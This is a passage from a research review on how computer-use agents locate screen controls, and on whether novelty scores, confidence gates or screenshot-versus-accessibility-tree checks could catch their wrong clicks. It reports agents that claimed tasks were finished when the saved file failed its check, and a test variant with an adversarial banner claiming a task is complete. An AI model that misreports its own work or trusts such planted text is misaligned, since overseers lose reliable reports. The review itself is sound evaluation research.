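Still, there is reason to expect controls missing from the accessibility tree to be unfamiliar somewhat more often. Liu, Xie and colleagues used trees to locate controls when they built their training set, which includes 17.1 million examples of matching a description to a place on the screen. A control missing from the tree gets into such a set only if someone finds it another way.

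### Filling the gaps from the picture

For the Mac panels, Liu, Xie and colleagues ran OmniParser on each screenshot and combined its boxes with the tree. They kept an element if its IoU with one of OmniParser's boxes exceeded 0.15, or if their exploration program had clicked on it. The overlap calculation can therefore also test whether an element has a visible counterpart. They needed such tests elsewhere because some trees also included elements that a dialog had covered, or gave the wrong positions.

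Muryn and colleagues built a whole tree from the screenshot. One model finds the controls, a second names each icon that has no text, and a third groups them. The naming model described Mac icons correctly 76% of the time, against 44% for the model inside OmniParser V2. GPT-4 both wrote the reference descriptions and judged the answers, so the absolute figures should be treated with some caution. The naming model was trained on phone icons and did worse on Mac icons that looked unlike them, which makes it least reliable on the unfamiliar icons that a cautious agent most needs named.

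*UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that locates controls without using the accessibility tree. The agent cuts the screenshot into candidate objects, reads any text, and labels each icon with the nearest text within 60 pixels if that text is informative. Otherwise, a vision model guesses the icon's function from the icon and its surroundings. Using nearby text suits phone apps, where a caption often sits under its icon. But in the photo editor, the word "Boat" is about 35 pixels from each of the three original icons, so the agent might mislabel all three as "Boat".

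The same agent has a gate. Before each action it computes a grounding confidence:

confidence = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × F

S is the similarity between the planned target and the label on the screen. F reflects whether the target is visible, whether a pop-up is in the way, and whether the right app is in front. Both run from 0 to 1. The agent acts at 0.7 or above, plans again at 0.3 or below, and in between acts and logs the step for possible checking later.

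On a tidy screen with the right app in front, F is 1 and the confidence can't fall below 0.4, so the agent will act however badly the label fits. A wrong label can also score well. If "Boat" and "hide the boat layer" have a similarity of 0.6, the confidence is 0.76, and the agent presses whichever icon it picked, without checking further.

### What current tools do when the tree lacks a control

When a control is missing from the accessibility tree, the usual response is to work from a screenshot instead. Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, normally has an agent act on elements from the tree. Playwright's *Vision Mode* covers canvases, maps and custom controls, and gives an example in which a settings icon is missing from the tree. The agent takes a screenshot, estimates that the icon is at (850, 45), moves the mouse there and clicks. The settings panel that opens has named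 fields, so the agent goes back to using the tree. In this example, the missing entry is a reason to change method, and the agent makes no extra check before clicking.

Cua's *What is computer use* describes a driver that returns the tree and a screenshot together, so the agent can notice what the tree leaves out. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give their agent a fixed rule to use the mouse after one targeted search of the tree misses a visible control. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) rank the accessibility tree first, then text recognised in the screenshot, then purely visual control.

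| Tool | Check around a click on something the tree lacks | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright | screenshot before and after | no such step in the guide |
| Cua | reads the state again after the click | no such step in the guide |
| Wang and colleagues | blocks the click if the window layout has changed since the screenshot | when only the user can supply a fact that affects scope, safety or an irreversible result |
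| Liu, Zhong and Shi | looks again after any action that changes something | not yet; a possible future step for high-risk actions |
| *UFO2* | checks that a control is visible and enabled when it runs several actions in a row | when the action meets preset risk criteria |
| Zhou and colleagues | grounding confidence | never at this step; it plans again |

None of the six agents treats a control's absence from the tree as a reason to ask for confirmation. The closest are the *UFO2* agent, which pauses for the user's consent before destructive actions, and Wang and colleagues' agent. Both rely on the agent correctly identifying the action it is about to take. An agent that mistakes the photo editor's delete icon for "hide" treats the action as harmless, so it has no reason to ask.

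The layout check doesn't help there either. Wang and colleagues compare the open windows, their stacking order and the active window with those in the last screenshot, and send a new screenshot if anything has changed. This catches a click aimed at a dialog that has since closed, but not a click on the wrong icon in an unchanged window. Their tool can also enlarge part of the screen to read small icons. This is currently optional, but the instructions could require it whenever a search of the tree fails.

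Switching to pixels is clearly an improvement for an agent that otherwise reads only the tree, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend recovering controls from pixels as a complement to the tree. But when the agent switches, it lacks the control's name, role and state, and can no longer press the element directly and be sure of hitting it.

### Whether the gaps go with mistakes

Most of these reports count gaps or describe repairs. Two have results that bear on mistakes, though neither tested a gate.

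The first is an error analysis in *UFO2*. Its developers reviewed by hand every failure of a basic version that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and got its controls only from the tree. On Windows Agent Arena, a set of 154 tasks, they attributed more than 62% of the failures to controls that the agent could not detect, often in LibreOffice, a free office suite. This is limited evidence for the sign because they reviewed only failures. A gate would also fire in tasks where the agent succeeded despite a poor tree, and they did not count those.

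Adding OmniParser's boxes fixed only 9.9% of the detection failures and raised the success rate from 23.4% to 26.6%, or about five more tasks. Either the parser missed many of the same controls, or the agent would have failed for other reasons even with them.

In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi sorted their Mac tasks by whether the key controls had useful accessibility data. Without their tool, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 45.22% of the tasks with good data and 27.78% of those with limited data. These percentages are consistent with 52 successes in 115 tasks and 10 in 36. On those counts, limited data was present in 26 of the 89 failures (29%) and 10 of the 62 successes (16%), and would predict failure with an AUROC of about 0.57. A gate that stopped the agent at all 36 limited tasks would miss 63 of the 89 failures.

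Even that figure may overstate how useful the sign is. The programs with limited data include video editors, whose timelines require precise dragging and would be hard to use even with a perfect accessibility tree. With Tactile installed, Codex completed 12 of the 36 limited-data tasks, up from 10 without it. That change is too small to separate the effect of missing data from the difficulty of the tasks.

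Both studies also score whole tasks, which can fail for reasons unrelated to any single click. A gate needs a record of whether each click's target was in the tree and whether the click was correct. Wang and colleagues' agent already produces the first part, because its rule makes it search the tree before using the mouse. Someone would still have to mark which of the clicks that followed were wrong.

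## Experiments with unfamiliar icons, layouts and software versions

Audits and engineering reports describe existing interfaces, so they can't separate the effect of an unusual appearance from everything else that makes a program hard to use. An experimenter can keep the task the same, change the icons, theme or software release, and count the extra mistakes. If unfamiliar appearance causes mistakes, a novelty score could work as a warning. If the model also shows some sign of trouble before it clicks, a gate could use that sign directly.

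### Rare icons on a desktop wallpaper

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, tested icons directly. They collected icons that have clear meanings but seldom appear in ordinary software, scattered them at random over a standard Windows wallpaper, and asked a model to find one. They knew where every icon was, so a program could sort each click into one of four types:

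- Correct: the click is inside the target icon.
- Biased: the click misses the target but lands within a set distance of it.
- Misleading: the click lands on or near another icon.
- Confusion: the click is near no icon at all.

The program checks for these in order, so it labels a click in the middle of the wrong icon "biased" if that icon is close enough to the target. In the photo editor, the hide and delete icons are only 4 pixels apart, so a "biased" click could delete the boat.

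The two models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, each have about two billion parameters and are specialised for finding controls. Tao and colleagues report that both did worse on the rare icons, even though the task is simple. Many of the wrong clicks were biased, and few were due to confusion. However, rarity may not be the only cause, because an icon on a bare wallpaper lacks the toolbar and neighbouring buttons that usually help identify it. The paper describes no matching test with common icons on the same wallpapers.

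These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the models found only about 75% to 78% of targets on ScreenSpot, while GPT-6 Astra finds a much larger share on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark's harder successor.

### Reading confidence from the digits

Tao and colleagues also proposed the Peak Sharpness Score (PSS) as a warning sign. These models write a click as text, such as "[0.71, 0.23]", with each coordinate running from 0 to 1 across the screen. For the first decimal place, the model gives each digit from 0 to 9 a value and writes the digit with the highest value. If the model is sure of 7, the values should rise steadily up to 7 and fall steadily after it.

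Call the ten values v₀ to v₉, the winning digit p and its value m. When p is between 1 and 8, the score is

PSS = 4.5 × w × m, where w = [p × |left slope| + (9 − p) × |right slope|] ÷ 9

The left slope is the average rise per digit from 0 to p, or (m − v₀) ÷ p. The right slope is the average change from p to 9. The distances cancel out, which leaves

PSS = ½ × m × (2m − v₀ − v₉)

When the winning digit is 0 or 9, there is only one slope, s = (v₉ − v₀) ÷ 9, and the score is 2 × |s| × m. The invented cases below use values from 0 to 1, and any digit not listed has the value 0.

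| Case | Values | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of 7 | 0.9 on 7, 0.05 each on 6 and 8 | ½ × 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.81 |
| Split between neighbours | 0.5 on 7, 0.25 each on 6 and 8 | ½ × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25 |
| Split between distant places | 0.5 on 7, 0.4 on 2, 0.1 on 3 | ½ × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25 |
| Sure of 9 | 0.9 on 9, 0.1 on 8 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

In the simplified formula, the score depends only on the winning value and the two end values, so it can't distinguish slight uncertainty about position from a choice between opposite sides of the screen. It is also low, at most about 0.22, whenever the winning digit is 0 or 9, which is a problem because programs often put toolbars near the edges of the screen.

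In the photo editor, the delete icon is at 0.9075 of the screen's width and the hide icon is at 0.93. The first decimal is 9 for both, so the score would be low even for a confident, correct click. Any hesitation between the two icons would appear in the second decimal, which the score doesn't use.

Tao and colleagues tested the score on ScreenSpot's ordinary screens by comparing right clicks with wrong ones. They report no test of whether it separates rare icons from common ones, so it is an error score rather than a novelty score. The table gives average scores. The "other wrong clicks" category combines the misleading and confusion types because ScreenSpot records only the target's position.

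| Model | Right clicks | Near misses | Other wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Individual scores vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of about 0.3. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC for separating correct clicks from the "other" wrong clicks would be about 0.76 for UGround, 0.66 for ShowUI and 0.52 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a larger general-purpose model. For near misses it would be below 0.6 in all three, and Tao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores of near misses and correct clicks. The score may therefore help catch a click in the wrong part of the screen, but it would rarely catch one that is 36 pixels off.

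Running the model a second time also raised its confidence in wrong answers. Tao and colleagues cropped the screenshot to 80% of its size around the first guess and ran the model on the crop. UGround's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.1%, but its average confidence score on wrong clicks in the "other" category rose from 0.25 to 0.46, almost as high as its original score on correct clicks.

### Changing how the same apps look

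*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) varies the appearance and content of whole apps. Its six simple web apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, take their colours, fonts and text from settings files. There are seven altered versions besides the default. Three change the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a font that imitates brush handwriting. Four change the content, using German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions or adversarial text such as a banner with a claim that the task is complete.

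Seven agents attempted fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. Many agents' success rates varied by more than 50% between versions. Kimi-VL, a small open model, went from 63% in its best version to 4% in its worst. Those two figures exclude tasks the agent never solved, but the table includes every task.

| Version | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Kimi-VL | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
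|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 78% | 21% | 41% |
| Dark theme | 69% | 81% | 12% | 5% |
| Black and white | 77% | 82% | 29% | 42% |
| Handwriting font | 76% | 84% | 23% | 43% |
| German text | 82% | 79% | 2% | 42% |
| Long descriptions | 78% | 82% | 12% | 19% |
| Misleading descriptions | 75% | 79% | 7% | 23% |
| Adversarial text | 75% | 81% | 2% | 23% |

UI-TARS, a small open model specialised for operating software from screenshots alone, had the biggest drop from a change of appearance. It fell from 41% to 5% in the dark theme, but the brush-style handwriting font had practically no effect on it. Dark themes are common and hardly any apps use brush lettering, so a good novelty score would have rated the font version as less familiar, even though the dark theme caused the larger drop.

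The dark theme's effect also depended on screen resolution. In a separate test at 1920 × 1080 pixels, UI-TARS scored 69% in the default theme and 6% in the dark one. At 1280 × 720 it scored 63% and 61%. If the model did poorly because the dark theme was unfamiliar, a smaller screenshot should not have fixed the problem. The cause is more likely something about how this model processes large dark images.

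The average results for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o changed little, but both models received the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, and a new colour or font doesn't alter the tree. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-4o with the tree succeeded every time, in every theme and language tried. With screenshots alone, its success rate never exceeded 11%. The steady averages therefore don't show that these models can read unfamiliar screens.

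Ullrich and colleagues also report large swings on single tasks for the stronger models. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded at forwarding a message in 20% of runs with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. But each version was probably run only a few times, since the reported success rates include 20%, 25% and 33.3%. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving a task in each of eight versions and tried it four times per version, the gap between its best and worst versions would average about 68 percentage points by chance alone. The drop in UI-TARS's average across all fifteen tasks is much stronger evidence that interface changes affect performance.

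Two possible signs of trouble in the recordings are looping, where the agent repeats an action or sequence of actions, and opening an app unrelated to the task. Failed runs averaged 1.5 loops, compared with 0.20 in successful runs. UI-TARS looped nearly twice as often in the dark theme as in the default theme, and it opened an unrelated app in 50% of dark-theme runs, compared with 5% of default-theme runs.

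The third sign, invalid commands, was less frequent when UI-TARS performed worse. The model produced 2.12 invalid commands per run in the default version but only 0.71 in the dark theme, where it nearly always failed. Wrong-app visits were also an unreliable sign for Kimi-VL, which opened the wrong app in 25% of default runs but never in the adversarial version, where it solved 2% of tasks.

Loops look like the most useful of the three, but they take several actions to form. A gate that counts them could stop an agent stuck on a page but couldn't prevent a single click on "delete".

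### Familiar controls that agents get wrong

Agents make many mistakes on controls that are not new. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 standard kinds of web control, such as date pickers, menus and sliders. Its 2,910 short tasks, built mostly from three popular libraries of ready-made controls, take a person 2.7 steps on average.

GPT-5.4 solved 83.8% of the tasks from screenshots alone. The average success rate across agents, however, was 24.4% for resizing a table column, 38.3% for dragging the divider between two panes, and 39.9% for setting a range slider. People do each of these in one or two steps. Among 8,864 failed runs from five models, the most common failures (20.2%) were calibration errors, where the agent grabs the right slider but keeps overshooting or undershooting the value. Every model is familiar with sliders, so a novelty score would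 not flag these errors.

Page layout was a better predictor. Moderate clutter lowered average success by 14.3 points for agents that work from pixels and by 0.2 points for agents with the accessibility tree. Compact spacing lowered it by 13.6 and 4.5 points, respectively. Of the seven kinds of difficulty that Guan and colleagues labelled when designing the tasks, the precision a task demands correlated most strongly with failure (0.44).

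A program can estimate some of this before a click from the size of each control and the gaps between controls, which it can get from the accessibility tree or from a detector that draws boxes around controls. In the photo editor, it would find 32-pixel icons with 4-pixel gaps. It would also flag tight toolbars in well-known programs, which would often be justified for an agent that clicks by coordinates.

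Of the failed runs, 55.8% ended in a loop. The share ranged from about 48% to 67% across causes of failure, so a loop indicates that the agent is stuck but is little help in finding out why. Guan and colleagues did not test controls made for a single program, so their results don't show how much harder those would be.

### Look-alike controls

A familiar appearance can cause mistakes. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) is a set of 2,753 questions about controls and larger regions of the screen that look alike but do different things. Similar-looking controls were found by comparing their embeddings, and only groups whose members had different functions were kept.

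Some questions highlight a control and ask what will happen if the user interacts with it. The wrong options include the functions of similar-looking controls and of unrelated items on the same screen. The table shows how often models chose each kind of wrong option, as a share of all questions about single controls.

| Model | Chose a look-alike's function | Chose an unrelated function |
|---|---|---|
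| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5 | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.2% | 15.7% |

The benchmark paper concludes that look-alikes trick all the models. The results clearly support this for the two open Qwen models, but GPT-5's mistakes on single controls are split almost evenly between the look-alike's function and an unrelated one. On questions about larger regions, such as toolbars and sidebars, GPT-5 chose the look-alike's function 9.1% of the time and an unrelated one 2.8% of the time.

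Other questions ask the model to locate a control. Most models that could do this reliably did better when the question described the control's appearance than when it described its function. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, scored 80.7% with descriptions of appearance and 71.1% with descriptions of function. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with function (67.7%) than with appearance (55.5%). GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below 7% with either wording, so their results mostly reflect trouble giving coordinates in this test.

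A user's instruction usually names a function, such as "hide the boat layer", so the agent has to infer what the icon for it looks like. The photo editor's delete icon resembles the "hidden" symbol in other programs, which misleads the agent and would also lower a novelty score based on embeddings.

A gate could instead check whether the chosen control has a close look-alike on the same screen. This would flag two similar gear icons in one window but miss the delete icon, whose look-alikes are in other programs. It would also flag most lists and calendars, because their rows or cells look alike.

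The results on crowding in *AutoGUI-v2* conflict with those of Guan and colleagues. *AutoGUI-v2* counts how many other elements have their centre within a box three times as wide and three times as tall as the target. Qwen3-VL-32B found 64.9% of controls with the fewest neighbours and 79.2% of those with the most. Neighbouring buttons can reveal a control's purpose, while clutter elsewhere on the page adds more places to click by mistake. A gate that only counted the elements on a screen could not separate these two effects.

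### New releases and invented programs

If unfamiliar software were generally harder for agents, they should do worse on recent releases, which have had less time to appear in training data. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested this with Deskif-Bench, a set of 255 tasks in six desktop programs, including the 3D editor Blender and the mapping program QGIS. They ran each task on four releases of the program with the same agent, time limit and checks.

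Agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of program and model. In QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33% to 65%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 41% to 69%. This is partly because newer releases have operations closer to what users want. To draw a map of national incomes in fixed-width bands, an agent in QGIS 3.10 had to build eleven bands one by one, and it failed. In QGIS 3.44, one operation creates them all, and the same agent succeeded.

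These agents used the programs' APIs rather than the screen, so the experiment isn't evidence about new icons or layouts. The newest releases also may not have been new to the models. LibreOffice 24.8, for example, came out in August 2024. Still, the results suggest that a program's release date is a poor measure of its difficulty.

The agents also gave little sign of their mistakes. In 581 runs, the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the check, so a gate that relies on the agent's own report would have missed all of these failures. In 416 of them, the agent had read the file back before reporting success.

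*SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on genuinely new screens. The researchers used AI coding agents to build 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, such as picture editors, mail programs and spreadsheets. Versions of the same kind of program had to differ in layout and in the shape and colour of their icons. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on recordings of tasks in these programs.

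They tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks in eight programs that did not appear in the training recordings. Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, rose from 41.39% (101 tasks) to 56.97% (139 tasks). Another copy of the model, trained on recordings from OSWorld's own programs, reached 61.48% (150 tasks). Training on the invented programs added 38 solved tasks, compared with 49 from training on the real ones.

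The gain is good evidence that practice on one set of programs carries over to others. But Qwen3.5-9B had probably seen real programs like the photo editor GIMP in its original training, so OSWorld wasn't entirely new to it. It also practised on invented programs of the same kinds, such as picture editors.

The invented programs are a cleaner test, because other models can't have seen them in training. Jin and colleagues wrote 120 tasks for twelve of the programs. The last column of the table gives the AUROC that a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every invented program and nothing else, would get for picking out the tasks a model failed, calculated from the published pass rates.

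| Model | OSWorld | Invented programs | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% | 0.55 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 79.5% | 60.0% | 0.61 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33.2% | 9.2% | 0.64 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 67.6% | 35.0% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Instruct) | 47.1% | 11.7% | 0.67 |

For GPT-5.4, even a perfect detector of new programs would predict failure no better than chance. A gate that stopped the model in every invented program would interrupt 89 tasks it could solve to catch 31 failures, and GPT-5.4 would fail about as often in the programs where the gate let it continue. For UI-TARS and EvoCUA, both specialised for computer use, novelty does seem to predict failure, but only weakly.

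These figures are rough because the two test sets differ in more than novelty. The tasks in the invented programs are harder because they include distracting objects that the agent must leave alone. OSWorld's tasks are public, and some models may have seen solutions to them. Both differences would exaggerate the effect of novelty, which makes GPT-5.4's equal scores on the two sets more striking.

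### Separating novelty from difficulty

A controlled experiment that changes only an interface's appearance can show that the change causes failures, but not that it does so because the new appearance is unfamiliar to the model. A dark theme may be familiar and still hard for a particular model to read, and a rare icon may be hard to find only because it has no toolbar around it.

One way around this is to control the training as well. Jin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one on recordings from OSWorld's programs and one on recordings from the invented programs, and tested each copy on both sets of tasks.

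| Training recordings | OSWorld | Invented programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld programs | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Invented programs | 57.0% | 40.0% |

Each copy does better than the other on the kind of software it practised with, by 4.5 points on OSWorld and 6.7 points on the invented programs. Both copies attempt the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't explain this. The advantage is only 11 tasks in one set and 8 in the other, so chance may account for much of it. It is also smaller than the gain from practising on the other kind of software, which was 15.6 points on OSWorld and 7.5 on the invented programs.

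The same design would work for icons. Researchers could draw two sets of new icons, train one copy of a model on each set, and test both copies on both sets in the same toolbars. Each icon would be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so its difficulty would cancel out. If they also recorded a novelty score before each click, they could measure how often a high score came before a wrong click.

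## Experiments on disagreement between the screen and the accessibility tree

Unlike a novelty score, a comparison of the screenshot with the accessibility tree does not require a stand-in for the model's training data. If the photo editor's screen shows the "Sky" layer highlighted while the tree lists "Boat" as selected, at least one is wrong, and an agent that receives both could notice the mismatch before it acts.

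Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested whether models notice when the screenshot and the structured data disagree. They built 735 probes, each with a real screenshot, the matching structured data, and a multiple-choice question about one element, such as what text it shows. The structured data, called "the tree" below, was the DOM for websites and Android's own tree for phones.

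| Probes | Number | How the tree and the screen differ |
|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | the researchers replaced one piece of text in the tree |
| Phone icons, images and switches | 50 | the tree lists the element as a text label |
| Desktop toolbar items | 60 | the tree lists an icon as text, or text as an icon |
| Live web pages | 225 | they differ without any editing |
| Suspect entries on phone screens | 250 | the screen may show nothing at that place |
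| Visible phone controls | 30 | no conflict; a test of eyesight |

### Changing one source at a time

On one web page, a highlighted control reads "Reservations". Zhang and colleagues kept the screenshot unchanged but replaced the control's text in the accessibility tree with "Budget Truck", which appears elsewhere on the page. They asked the model the same question with only the screenshot, only the tree, both in agreement, and both in conflict. Only the edited value differs between the last two conditions, so if the model's answer changes, the edit caused it. The right answer is always what a person would see on the screen.

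Their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), leaves out the cases where the model simply can't read the screen:

PFG = (probes read correctly from the screenshot alone, but answered with the tree's value under conflict) ÷ (probes read correctly from the screenshot alone)

Suppose a model answers ten probes and reads eight correctly from the screenshot alone. When it also receives the conflicting tree, it gives the tree's value on six probes, five of which are among the eight it read correctly. The gap is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. The sixth doesn't count because the model got it wrong without the tree.

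The table gives the results for text on web pages.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Gave the tree's value under conflict | PFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

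Every model could read the screen but often gave the tree's value instead. The 120 probes come from only 29 groups of pages, so Zhang and colleagues also computed intervals that account for similar pages giving similar results. The lowest bound for any model was 0.17, well above zero.

A model might have passed the screenshot test by guessing from the rest of the page. To rule this out, the researchers showed the four open models a tight crop of the target and counted only the probes the models got right from the crop. The gap changed by at most about 0.06, and it grew for most of the models.

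To look for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers blanked the part of the input that spelled the wrong value. The model then returned to the on-screen answer in 63% of the cases where it had followed the tree, compared with 3% when they blanked the same amount of randomly chosen tree text. Trimming the rest of the tree or reformatting it changed the rate at which GPT-5.4 followed the tree by at most 0.03. Shortening trees to save space is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that most shortening methods overlook how the tree's structure differs from the visual layout.

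The models were much harder to mislead about pictures. When the tree listed a phone icon or switch as a text label, five of the seven models answered according to the screen on 80% to 98% of probes. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers trained to act on lists of elements.

### The human comparison

Two people answered 120 of the edited probes using the same screenshot and tree. They picked the on-screen value 94% to 95% of the time and the tree's value 3% of the time. Most of their other answers were "cannot tell", given on small, blurry crops of web pages.

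The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people were asked to pick the value on the screen while the models got a neutral prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source, it gave the tree's value on 10% of the web-text conflicts, down from 55%, and its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. So GPT-5.4, at least, can resolve most of these conflicts correctly when told to trust the screenshot, but doesn't do so by default.

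### Why the text tends to win

Many models generally follow text over images when the two conflict. *Words or Vision* (2025) calls this "blind faith in text", although *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found several models that favour the image.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both. They gave four small open models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, and fitted this rule:

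s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds that the model picks the text's answer over the picture's. The term e_T is the evidence from the text, e_V is the evidence from the picture (negative when it favours the picture's answer), and π₀ is the model's preference before it gets either. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much the model relies on each source.

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives more weight to pictures (β_V = 1) than to text (β_T = 0.6) and has no prior preference. If the text evidence is 2 and the picture evidence is −1, then s = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and the model picks the text's answer 55% of the time. If blurring the picture shrinks its evidence to −0.5, that rises to 67%.

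Barua and colleagues found that text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as picture evidence on clean inputs. A model can read an answer directly from a passage but has to infer it from a picture. They used documents and photographs rather than software, but an accessibility tree has the same advantage over a screenshot.

Relying on the tree is sensible when the screen is unreadable. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 180 more probes in which they blurred the target and kept the tree correct. From the blurred screenshot alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B were right 54% and 59% of the time, close to guessing. With the correct tree, they were right 95% and 100% of the time. But when the tree was also wrong, the models repeated its value 84% and 92% of the time. Agents should therefore not be told to ignore the tree altogether, and comparing the two sources can't show whether the tree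 is correct when the screen is illegible.

### Stale values on live pages

Edited trees might not resemble those an agent meets in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used a crawler to collect real differences from 38 live websites. It looked for three kinds: an aria-label (a name the developer writes for screen readers) that differs from the visible text, a title (tooltip text) that differs from the visible text, and a stale value. To find stale values, the crawler saved the tree, waited, and then took the screenshot, by which time some clocks, counters and price tickers had changed.

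Two AI annotators confirmed the on-screen value in 182 of the 225 cases the crawler found, and the rest were dropped. Models gave the accessibility tree's value on at most 8% of the probes with a differing aria-label or title. On probes with stale values, they gave the tree's value 38% of the time (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), 45% (OS-Atlas-7B), 76% (Qwen3-VL-30B) and 88% (InternVL3-8B). The rates for stale values are rough because only 42 such probes, from 11 sites, remained. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lower end of the 95% interval is 25%.

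The test also assumes that the screenshot is newer than the tree. If an agent took the screenshot first and read the tree afterwards, the tree's value would be the right answer. A mismatch on a ticker shows that one source is out of date but not which one. Capturing both again works for a page that has finished loading, but a clock showing seconds may never match.

A page can also change after both captures, while the agent is choosing its action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a check that monitors the page during this time and cancels the click if the page has changed. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and prevented the wrong actions in their tests, whereas a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advert, can also trigger the check.

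### Labels that differ for good reasons

Many differences between the screen and the tree are intentional. WebAIM's *Decoding Label and Name for Accessibility* defines a label as what a page presents to the user and a name as what it presents to software. According to Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name*, developers should include the visible text in the name, but the two need not match exactly. A button that shows "Save" may have the name "Save harbour.img", which helps a blind user without harming an agent.

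Zhang and colleagues' crawler had already skipped cases where one text contains the other. Even so, 140 of the 182 remaining differences were aria-labels and titles, which hardly ever misled a model. The table estimates, from the published rates, what two gates would do on these probes: one that fires at every difference and one that fires only at stale values.

| Model | Answers taken from the tree | Useful stops, every difference | Useful stops, stale values only |
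|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 of 178 (11%) | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 27 | 27 of 179 (15%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 34 | 34 of 181 (19%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 41 | 41 of 176 (23%) | 37 of 42 (88%) |

A gate that fired at every difference between the screen and the tree would raise mostly false alarms, even for the model that followed the tree most. The narrower gate would be right far more often and would miss few errors, except with OS-Atlas-7B, where it would miss 8 of 27. A crawler's rules determined the mix of differences on these 38 sites, so neither gate's real false-alarm rate is known. A gate that compared raw text would also stop at every label like "Save harbour.img".

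A builder can get close to the narrower gate by having a program compare the words it reads from the screenshot with only the element's visible text, which the DOM stores separately from its aria-label and title. This is harder with an accessibility tree alone, because browsers use an aria-label in place of the visible text when they work out an element's name.

### Entries with nothing on the screen

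Some tree entries match nothing visible. In *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale*, Li, Baechler and colleagues (2022) had 15 workers label the entries on 59,555 screens from Rico, the 2017 collection of Android screens. The workers flagged at least one invalid entry on 22,273 screens, or 37.4%. About one entry in nine was invalid, and Zhang and colleagues put the share at 10.6%. With about 23 entries per screen, an affected screen would have six or seven invalid ones on average.

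"Invalid" entries include ghosts, which match nothing on the screen, as well as boxes that only partly cover their object and greyed-out items behind an open dialog. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 250 of the flagged entries, and both agreed that the element was absent for only 114 of them. Ghosts therefore make up less than 10.6% of the entries Li and colleagues labelled. But Li and colleagues had first removed entries that simple rules could catch, such as those completely covered by other elements, so an agent that reads the raw tree would encounter more ghosts.

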